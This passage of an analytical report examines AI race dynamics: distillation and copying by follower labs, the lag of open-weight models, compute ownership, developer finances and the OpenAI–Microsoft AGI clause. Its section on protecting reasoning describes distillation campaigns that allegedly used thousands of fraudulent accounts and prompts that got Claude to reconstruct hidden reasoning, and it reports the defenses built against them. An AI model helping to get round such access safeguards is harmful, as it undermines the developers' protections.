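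A follower that copies the leader's methods still needs time and experiments to catch up. Even if it understood a new method on the day of release, it might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The follower also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, so copying has not freed them from experiments.

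Larger developers also copy smaller ones, which is easy when a developer with less compute publishes its model and methods. Researchers move in both directions too. Epoch AI doubts that copying favors the smaller side enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Automated research could make each leak more valuable. If experiments are the main bottleneck, a rumor about which of a hundred ideas worked could save a follower most of the experiments it would otherwise run.

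### Training on the leader's outputs

In the strict sense, distillation means training a smaller model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to all possible next words. A rival with only ordinary access to a model usually trains its own model on the answers, and people now call this distillation too.

Distillation should help followers more than leaders, because the developer with the best model has no stronger model to distill. It can distill its own models into cheaper versions, but this does not improve its best model.

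The size of the benefit is uncertain. Epoch AI examined the models DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary ones to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems. The next table compares R1 with the distilled models. AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

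| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but only just over a third of its score on AIME. A developer that judged distillation by MATH alone would conclude that it had copied nearly all of R1's ability.

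Evidence from wider sets of tests points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training included other improvements besides distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably distilled versions of its large ones. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but some mini models do much worse than the large ones on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. It is not clear how savings in tokens or parameters translate into savings in compute.

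Distillation does not require much data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. But AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower has to build the systems for that and pay for the compute.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes, from evidence it calls limited, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably does not close it. If the reduction is three- to fivefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could train as if it had a third to a half as much as the leader. This would help it build a better AI researcher, but once research is automated, it would still have only a tenth as many chips as the leader for running copies of that researcher and testing their ideas.

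### How far behind the followers are

Despite these limits, followers have stayed close. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute.

Many estimates of the lag use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because most of the leading ones come from Chinese developers that are short of compute. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

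The lag in months is shorter partly because of how Epoch AI measures it. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It therefore counts the lag from when closed models pulled ahead of that level, which may be long after they first reached it. It also treats an open model as having caught up if its score is lower, but not significantly lower. If the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than that of the closed model it is catching up to, the lag grows to six months.

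The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a wider range of skills in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figure here, in its summary of an October finding on GLM-5.3.

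| Open-weight model | Skills tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January–May 2026 | general | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | general | about 8 months | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | general | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that this did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary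 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's newest model significantly below the most recent frontier models.

These figures may understate the true gap. The online analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. CAISI's results fit this. GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but they scored 42% and 78% on PortBench, which CAISI has not published. The gap may be smaller on the public test partly because both models scored near the maximum, which left little room for the better one to score higher.

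Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for followers. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, so some followers may be closer to the frontier than their open-weight models suggest. But leaders also have unreleased models, which makes the real gap larger.

### What a lag in months means when progress speeds up

A lag of four months measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level, not how much better they are now. In June 2026, the tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) showed GLM-5.2 scoring 51 on a widely used index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60. In *On Kimi K3*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, fewer than before, "but the months are denser now".

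As a rough calculation, if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, four months of progress multiplies it by about 1.4. If progress were eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for the start of full automation, four months would multiply it by about 19.

The lag might also shrink, because followers could use their own AI researchers to reconstruct methods more quickly, though training would still take time. If the lag stayed at four months and the decisive period lasted six, the follower would spend the first four months of that period with models no better than those the leader had before the acceleration began.

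All these measurements come from a time when the leaders sold most of their best models and followers could learn from them, so they are a poor guide to what happens if the leaders stop selling those models.

### Protecting a model's reasoning

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread their requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The table's token count assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

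| Company | Exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | coding agents, tool use |

DeepSeek's total is less than the 4 billion tokens it used to distill R1 into smaller models. That total might have helped with particular skills, but it is too small to explain how DeepSeek kept up overall. The totals for Moonshot and MiniMax are large enough to matter a good deal.

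Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says it is highly confident in these links. But it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

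Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, because a student model can learn from it how to reach the answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to these traces. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct the traces. The campaigns also adapted quickly, with MiniMax redirecting nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

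Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new protections cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and bans or restricts repeat offenders, whom it also charges for blocked requests.

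A 90% cut would leave a campaign of MiniMax's size with 13 billion tokens, still three times what DeepSeek used to distill R1, while a 99% cut would leave 1.3 billion, less than DeepSeek used. Anthropic made the measurement itself and can only count the distillation it detects.

It is too early to say how much the protections slow followers down. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, and cites a report that hidden reasoning is causing problems for DeepSeek. But the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, so a longer lag would not show which measure had worked. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, however, reports that a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka has Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matching the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released only 64 days earlier. But Moonshot may have collected its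 training data before the protections took effect.

### Keeping the best model inside the company

A developer can go further and not sell its best model at all. Anthropic came close to this in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Followers sometimes hold back models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

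CAISI's results show how much capability outsiders lacked without access to Mythos Preview. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, while Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, but GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling, scored 78%. For that kind of programming, a follower could learn from GPT-5.5 instead. Holding a model back therefore protects a leader much less if a competitor sells one about as good, unless the leading developers agree to act together.

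Automated research gives developers a stronger reason to withhold their models. Once a model can do research by itself, selling access to it could help Whitfill's fast follower catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own AI research.

Alexander also expects developers to prefer using their chips for their own research. If progress is very fast, keeping a model private for only a few months could create a large lead.

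Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by stopping both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic is lobbying for those measures, but its forecast implies that leaks are a large part of why the race is close today.

The main cost of secrecy is lost revenue, even when the protection is only partial. Anthropic says its defenses against distillation have meant turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A developer that sold only older models could lose far more, because it would compete with much cheaper open-weight models. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

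If open models are four to seven months behind and a leader sells only models that are six months old, many customers could get a similar model for less. Followers would take somewhat longer to catch up if they had depended on the leader's newest models for training data. The leader would also learn less from customers, because they wouldn't be using its best models. In Sytsma's simulations, learning from customer use is one of the ways a leader extends its advantage.

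A developer could instead give up only its least important sales. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says the leading developers do not publish even their older models' weights, partly because they fear distillation. This protects them less than withholding the newest model would, but they probably lose less revenue too.

### Stolen weights

None of this helps if a rival steals the best model's weights. CAISI downloaded the weights Z.ai had published for GLM-5.2, ran the model on rented Nvidia chips and reproduced Z.ai's reported results on two benchmarks. A competent thief could do much the same with stolen weights, provided they had enough chips and the software to run the model.

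A thief who had the model's weights could read every reasoning trace and distill the model in the strict sense, by training another model on its full output probabilities. Nobody can withdraw the copies once they circulate, as AISI notes of open-weight models.

A stolen model still has limited value in a race. The weights do not include the training data, the code that produced the model or a record of which experiments failed. The thief's other software might remain worse than the leader's, though the stolen model could help improve it. A compute-poor thief could also run only a tenth as many copies as the leader. The leader would also keep improving its model. At the fast pace in the calculation above, the leader's software would be about 19 times as efficient as the thief's copy after four months. To keep up, the thief would have to break in again or make very good use of the stolen model.

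A thief with as many chips as the leader would not have most of these problems. It could run as many AI researchers as the leader from the first day and test their ideas just as quickly. Theft is therefore most dangerous to the leader when the thief is another large developer or a government with large data centers.

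## Who has the compute, and whether the gap widens

Few organizations have as many chips as the leading AI developers. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match each developer's peak operations per second. The last column compares them with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the time (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

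| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI may not have had more compute than Google DeepMind, because the estimated ranges for the two overlap almost completely. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from power capacity and spending. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI warns that the figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain.

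OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. These gaps are much smaller than the tenfold gap between compute-rich and compute-poor developers. In the two-developer calculation above, with λ at 0.6, a target that takes OpenAI 12 months would take Anthropic about 15 months and SpaceXAI about 22.

Epoch AI's estimates of compute use do not yet cover Chinese developers, so the evidence on them is less complete. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, which would be at most about 13% of the 386,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2024. Z.ai's yearly spending on R&D compute was about 4% of OpenAI's in 2024, and MiniMax's was about 3%. Larger companies such as Alibaba presumably have far more compute, but it is unclear how much of it their AI researchers can use.

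The ranking can also change quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, so a leading developer that added no compute in that time would have fallen to last place by a wide margin.

### Owning chips and being able to use them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Five large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But a company's AI lab may get to use only some of the chips the company owns. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's chips, because Google rents many to other companies and needs others for its own products.

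SpaceX, which bought xAI, now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own model, Grok. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that xAI had been the only major independent AI developer to own most of its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, expected in December 2026. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. Anthropic could then lose a large part of its compute within a few months if SpaceX decided it needed the chips more.

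Customers use another large part of each developer's compute, roughly half in OpenAI's case in 2025. According to its filing for an initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27% went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to free use of Claude. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least 66% went to training, research and internal use, up from about 51% a year earlier.

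Anthropic may therefore have been closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic used 51–66% of its own fleet for R&D, it had 610,000 to 790,000 H100-equivalents for that work. On these figures, OpenAI had 1.5 times as much total compute as Anthropic but only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much research compute. The calculation is rough because it applies shares of spending to chip counts, and because Anthropic's internal use includes work unrelated to research.

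The high research share is surprising because Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded the available compute. It could presumably have sold more by using more of its chips to serve customers. The company manages all its compute as a single pool and does not disclose the split.

### Where the capability ranking differs

Test results and sales in 2026 did not follow the compute ranking very closely. Anthropic was third in compute, but its Mythos Preview narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on CAISI's private programming test. OpenAI also spent much of the year trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and productivity tools, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

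Compute alone does not explain why Anthropic made the jump in hacking ability that AISI recorded in April 2026 and Meta did not. Meta's estimated compute was only about a sixth below Anthropic's. The two models behind the jump came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google DeepMind did not produce one either, though it had about as much compute as OpenAI. However, hacking is only one skill, and Meta's true compute could be as low as half of Anthropic's estimate.

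Grok fits the compute ranking better, because SpaceXAI ranked last of the five in compute. The size of a single cluster can mislead, though. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, and in 2025 Epoch AI knew of no larger AI supercomputer, but xAI's rivals had more compute in total, spread over several sites. SpaceX later decided to rent out capacity, which suggests that it expected to earn more from rent than from using all of it on Grok, though it may also have needed the cash.

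Chinese developers are the biggest exception, because they have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute. Much of this is probably due to the copying and distillation described above. The American evidence fits a looser version of the compute argument, in which a developer needs a very large number of chips to compete at the frontier, but having 1.5 times as many as a rival is not enough to beat that rival.

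### From better models to more chips

The end-2025 ranking is a poor predictor of how a race will end if success brings in more chips. A developer with a better model attracts more customers and uses their payments, along with investors' money, to pay for compute. The extra compute helps it build the next model and serve more customers. This loop can work without automated research.

Anthropic, which had less compute than OpenAI, is the clearest example so far of a developer whose product could pay for much more compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts its revenue for all of 2025 at $4.6 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17.0 billion. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

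The table compares the two companies' finances in late 2026 and shows what each figure rests on.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | about $10 billion (press reports of an investor presentation) | $17.0 billion (company filing) |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) | $0.6 billion (company filing) |
| Annualized revenue | about $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) | $81 billion at the end of October (company filing) |
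| Cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion (unnamed sources) | not given |
| Compute commitments | about $750 billion by 2030 (press report) | $900.9 billion, partly through 2045 (company filing) |

OpenAI's quarterly figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and its cash burn from CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue comes from The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), and its commitments from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

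The revenue figures somewhat exaggerate Anthropic's lead. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). Annualized revenue is an even rougher measure, because it projects a short period of sales over a whole year. According to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026), a reported figure of about $70 billion for OpenAI later came down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting.

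Neither company's capital spending shows how much compute it is adding, because cloud companies and other suppliers buy most of the chips. Payment commitments are a better guide. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is about 87% of its annualized revenue in October, and about four times its annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026. Anthropic needs growing sales or money from investors to cover its other costs.

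OpenAI relies more heavily on investors. It committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, but a forecast that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027 implies about $35 billion in 2026. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, so it can cover the difference for some time.

OpenAI's experience also shows that more compute does not guarantee more sales. OpenAI told investors in an April 2026 memo that its compute lead over Anthropic was large and widening, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed*. That autumn, according to unnamed sources, OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed flat for two months after a disappointing reception for GPT-6.2. By the end of November, it was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. Anthropic added $10 billion of annualized revenue in October alone.

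#### Whether OpenAI's lead is growing

The memo put OpenAI's capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI expected its own capacity to be in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027 and Anthropic's to be 7 or 8. Six months later, Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, put Anthropic on a path to 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028.

If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts in 2027 and Anthropic has 7.5, OpenAI will have 1.6 times as much compute as Anthropic, up from 1.4 times. If Anthropic has 9.5, the ratio will fall to about 1.3. The memo's claim that the gap was widening therefore depended on a guess about how much compute Anthropic would have, and Anthropic was buying compute very quickly.

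Some of these plans will fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI had secured 10 gigawatts of compute capacity in the United States, including 2 from Amazon, several years ahead of its 2029 target. But 3 of the 10 had been under contract for less than 90 days. OpenAI had also paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

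#### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

The companies that supply AI developers with chips and computing capacity also have reasons to fund them. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, which all supply it with chips or computing capacity. Some of that money will go back to them as payment for compute.

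This helps a fast-growing developer buy more compute than its customers could pay for. It also exposes the developer to its suppliers' financial problems. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips, and that it may get less capacity, or get it late, if that financing becomes unavailable.

The loop can also reverse if sales stall, because a developer with large commitments may have to cut research staff or sell its capacity to a rival. An earlier estimate put Anthropic's spending at $518 billion, and about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to Reuters figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

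### What slows the loop

AI developers have to wait for the chips they order, and larger orders take longer to arrive. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the wait at different levels of investment.

| Main constraint | Compute investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
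| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The wait for new compute grows by about a year, on average, with each tenfold increase in the amount. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if its spending trend continued, but that longer waits would delay this until about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be much smaller, and a determined developer can sometimes move faster, as xAI did with Colossus.

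The slowdown is hard to see so far. Based on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the company's compute stock had been growing about 2.2 times a year. OpenAI's 2026 compute budget was about triple its 2025 budget. But much of the compute a company uses in 2026 comes from decisions it made in 2024 and 2025, so a slowdown caused by longer waits would appear late.

Longer waits should in principle help smaller developers, because a developer with $1 billion of compute can grow tenfold by getting a large data center built, while one with $30 billion might need new chip factories to do the same. But both want chips from the same factories, and suppliers may prefer the customer that can sign a ten-year contract.

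The delay matters most if automated research produces a short burst of very fast progress. Chips ordered after the burst begins will probably arrive after it ends, so the race would depend on chips ordered two or three years earlier and on whatever compute a developer could rent at short notice. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Yet some of the Google-designed chips it has ordered will not arrive until 2028–2031.

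#### The price of compute at short notice

Anthropic has already tried to avoid the delay by buying short-term compute. It spent $5.0 billion on this in the third quarter of 2026, and says it costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. That spending, together with $2.0 billion in charges for a donation program, turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

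The same delay helps to explain Anthropic's good results earlier in the year. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company had bought most of its capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so its compute costs stayed much the same when demand surged. Using the $2.08 to predict how fast the loop can grow would be too optimistic, because new compute may cost more or arrive before there are customers for it.

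Developers are also looking for smaller sites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* describes talks about existing facilities of 20–30 megawatts in Britain, the Nordic countries and the United States. About 18 such sites would match the 460 megawatts Anthropic is renting at one development in West Virginia. Small sites are poorly suited to large training runs, in which thousands of chips have to work closely together, but they can serve customers, which would free the big clusters for research.

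#### Power, memory and export controls

Power can delay a data center even after a developer has the chips. Local opposition over land, noise, water and electricity blocked 45 American projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users. Some data centers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, though plans on that scale will also compete for equipment and permits.

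Epoch AI's table leaves out memory. AI chips need specialized high-speed memory, so a shortage of it would delay deliveries even if the chip factories had spare capacity. A long-term contract would then be worth more, because suppliers would have to choose which customers to serve first.

Unlike these limits, export controls slow down only some developers. A Chinese company with a popular model can earn the money for more chips but may not be able to buy the best ones, or may have to pay much more for them. The controls therefore weaken the link between revenue and compute for Chinese developers, while leaving more chips for American developers to buy.

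### RAND's model of a lasting lead

In his RAND report, Sytsma examines whether this loop could ever make a leader permanently impossible to catch. He calls such a lead a decisive economic advantage. In his model of two economies, the gaps that matter here are in technology, its use and hardware.

Each gap has a natural tendency to close or grow. Call the yearly rate λx for technology and λz for use, with negative numbers for gaps that close. Two more numbers link the gaps. β is how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology increases use. When hardware is plentiful and both gaps would close if left alone, the lead still grows if

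β × ρ > λx × λz

Suppose the technology gap closes at 15% a year and the gap in use at 20%, so the right side is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.2, the left side is 0.04 and the leader pulls away. If both are 0.1, it is 0.01 and the follower catches up.

When hardware is scarce, the important link is μ, which measures how strongly extra income leads to extra hardware. A lead then grows if

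β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

where λh is the natural rate at which the hardware gap closes. With λx at −0.15, λh at −0.2 and β at 0.5, the lead grows if μ is 0.05 but shrinks if μ is 0.003. Sytsma's range for μ runs from 0.003, roughly the current level of investment, to 0.1, which would resemble a wartime mobilization. A shortage of hardware therefore slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead if the leader reinvests enough of its income.

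Sytsma's threshold for extreme dominance is a hundredfold income gap that is still growing. The outcome figures here are secondhand. Reportedly, 40–60% of 4,000 parameter combinations reached the threshold, and 96% of those involved technology gaps that grew by themselves. Another 82 runs reached it through accumulation alone. The median time to the threshold was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The counts are at least consistent with each other, since 82 is 4% of about 2,050, or roughly half of 4,000.

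These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He let λx vary from −0.30 to 0.50. If the simulations cover that range evenly, the technology gap grows in five out of eight of them before any other feedback begins. He derived the upper limit by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters, and that a quarter of the speedup survives copying by the follower. If only a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5.

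The model can help explain competition between companies, because the same links exist there. Anthropic's customers pay for its chips, which help it improve Claude. The link from income to hardware may be much stronger in a company than in an economy. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year are close to its entire annualized revenue, while in Sytsma's most extreme case an economy devotes 10% of its output to AI hardware.

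Other differences between Sytsma's model and the AI industry favor the follower. In the model, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve even at the fastest natural closing rate, while AI developers often match a rival's methods within months. A follower's hardware in the model also depends much more on its own economy's income, whereas a company can spend money it has not earned, as OpenAI does, or rent chips from a competitor, as Anthropic does.

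Unlike an economy, a company can also go bankrupt, or a richer company can buy it along with its chips. The model's decade-long timescales cannot predict a race that might last a year or two, and a hundredfold gap is far from current conditions. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's reported revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, and OpenAI had begun the year with more compute.

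## What declaring AGI changes

A company's access to money, chips and other developers' models can depend on its contracts as well as on its research. From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main cloud supplier and a large shareholder, included terms under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

The two companies therefore needed to agree on what counted as AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is too vague for a contract because it leaves open how to measure the work, how large a margin is enough and who decides.

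### Who gained from a declaration

The agreement went through four versions, and the value of declaring AGI changed with each.

| Version | What a declaration would have done | Who gained from an early one | Who gained from a late one, or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Ended Microsoft's commercial rights | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023, as reported | The same, but only once OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI, if it could meet the test | Microsoft |
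| October 2025 | Ended Microsoft's exclusivity, research rights and revenue share, and lifted a compute limit on Microsoft | Mostly OpenAI | Mostly Microsoft |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Neither | Neither |

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Willison describes the clause as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 wording does not make clear whether Microsoft could have kept older models it had already licensed.

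Microsoft would not be allowed to use the best result of the research it was paying for, so it stood to gain from a late declaration or none. In principle, OpenAI stood to gain from an early one, but it needed Microsoft's money and data centers and could have lost both by making a doubtful early claim.

#### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had made the definition much more concrete. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors. Neither company had disclosed the agreement, and Willison takes these details from a TechCrunch summary.

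The test favored Microsoft, because its rights would last until it could expect its own payout. It was also a poor measure of progress in AI research, since OpenAI could automate its research with a model it never sold, or earn $100 billion from a very good office assistant that did nothing to improve its algorithms. The word "ability" was also open to dispute, because OpenAI could have claimed that a system was capable of earning that much long before the system did.

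#### The October 2025 terms

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft and a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of the company. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Whatever the panel decided, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, with safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

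The research rights mattered most for a race, because they included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. If OpenAI had built the GPT-8 in Whitfill's example and kept it in-house so that no rival could do research with it, Microsoft would still have had rights to it until the panel verified a declaration of AGI or 2030 arrived. After a verified declaration, Microsoft would have kept its rights to other models' architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them.

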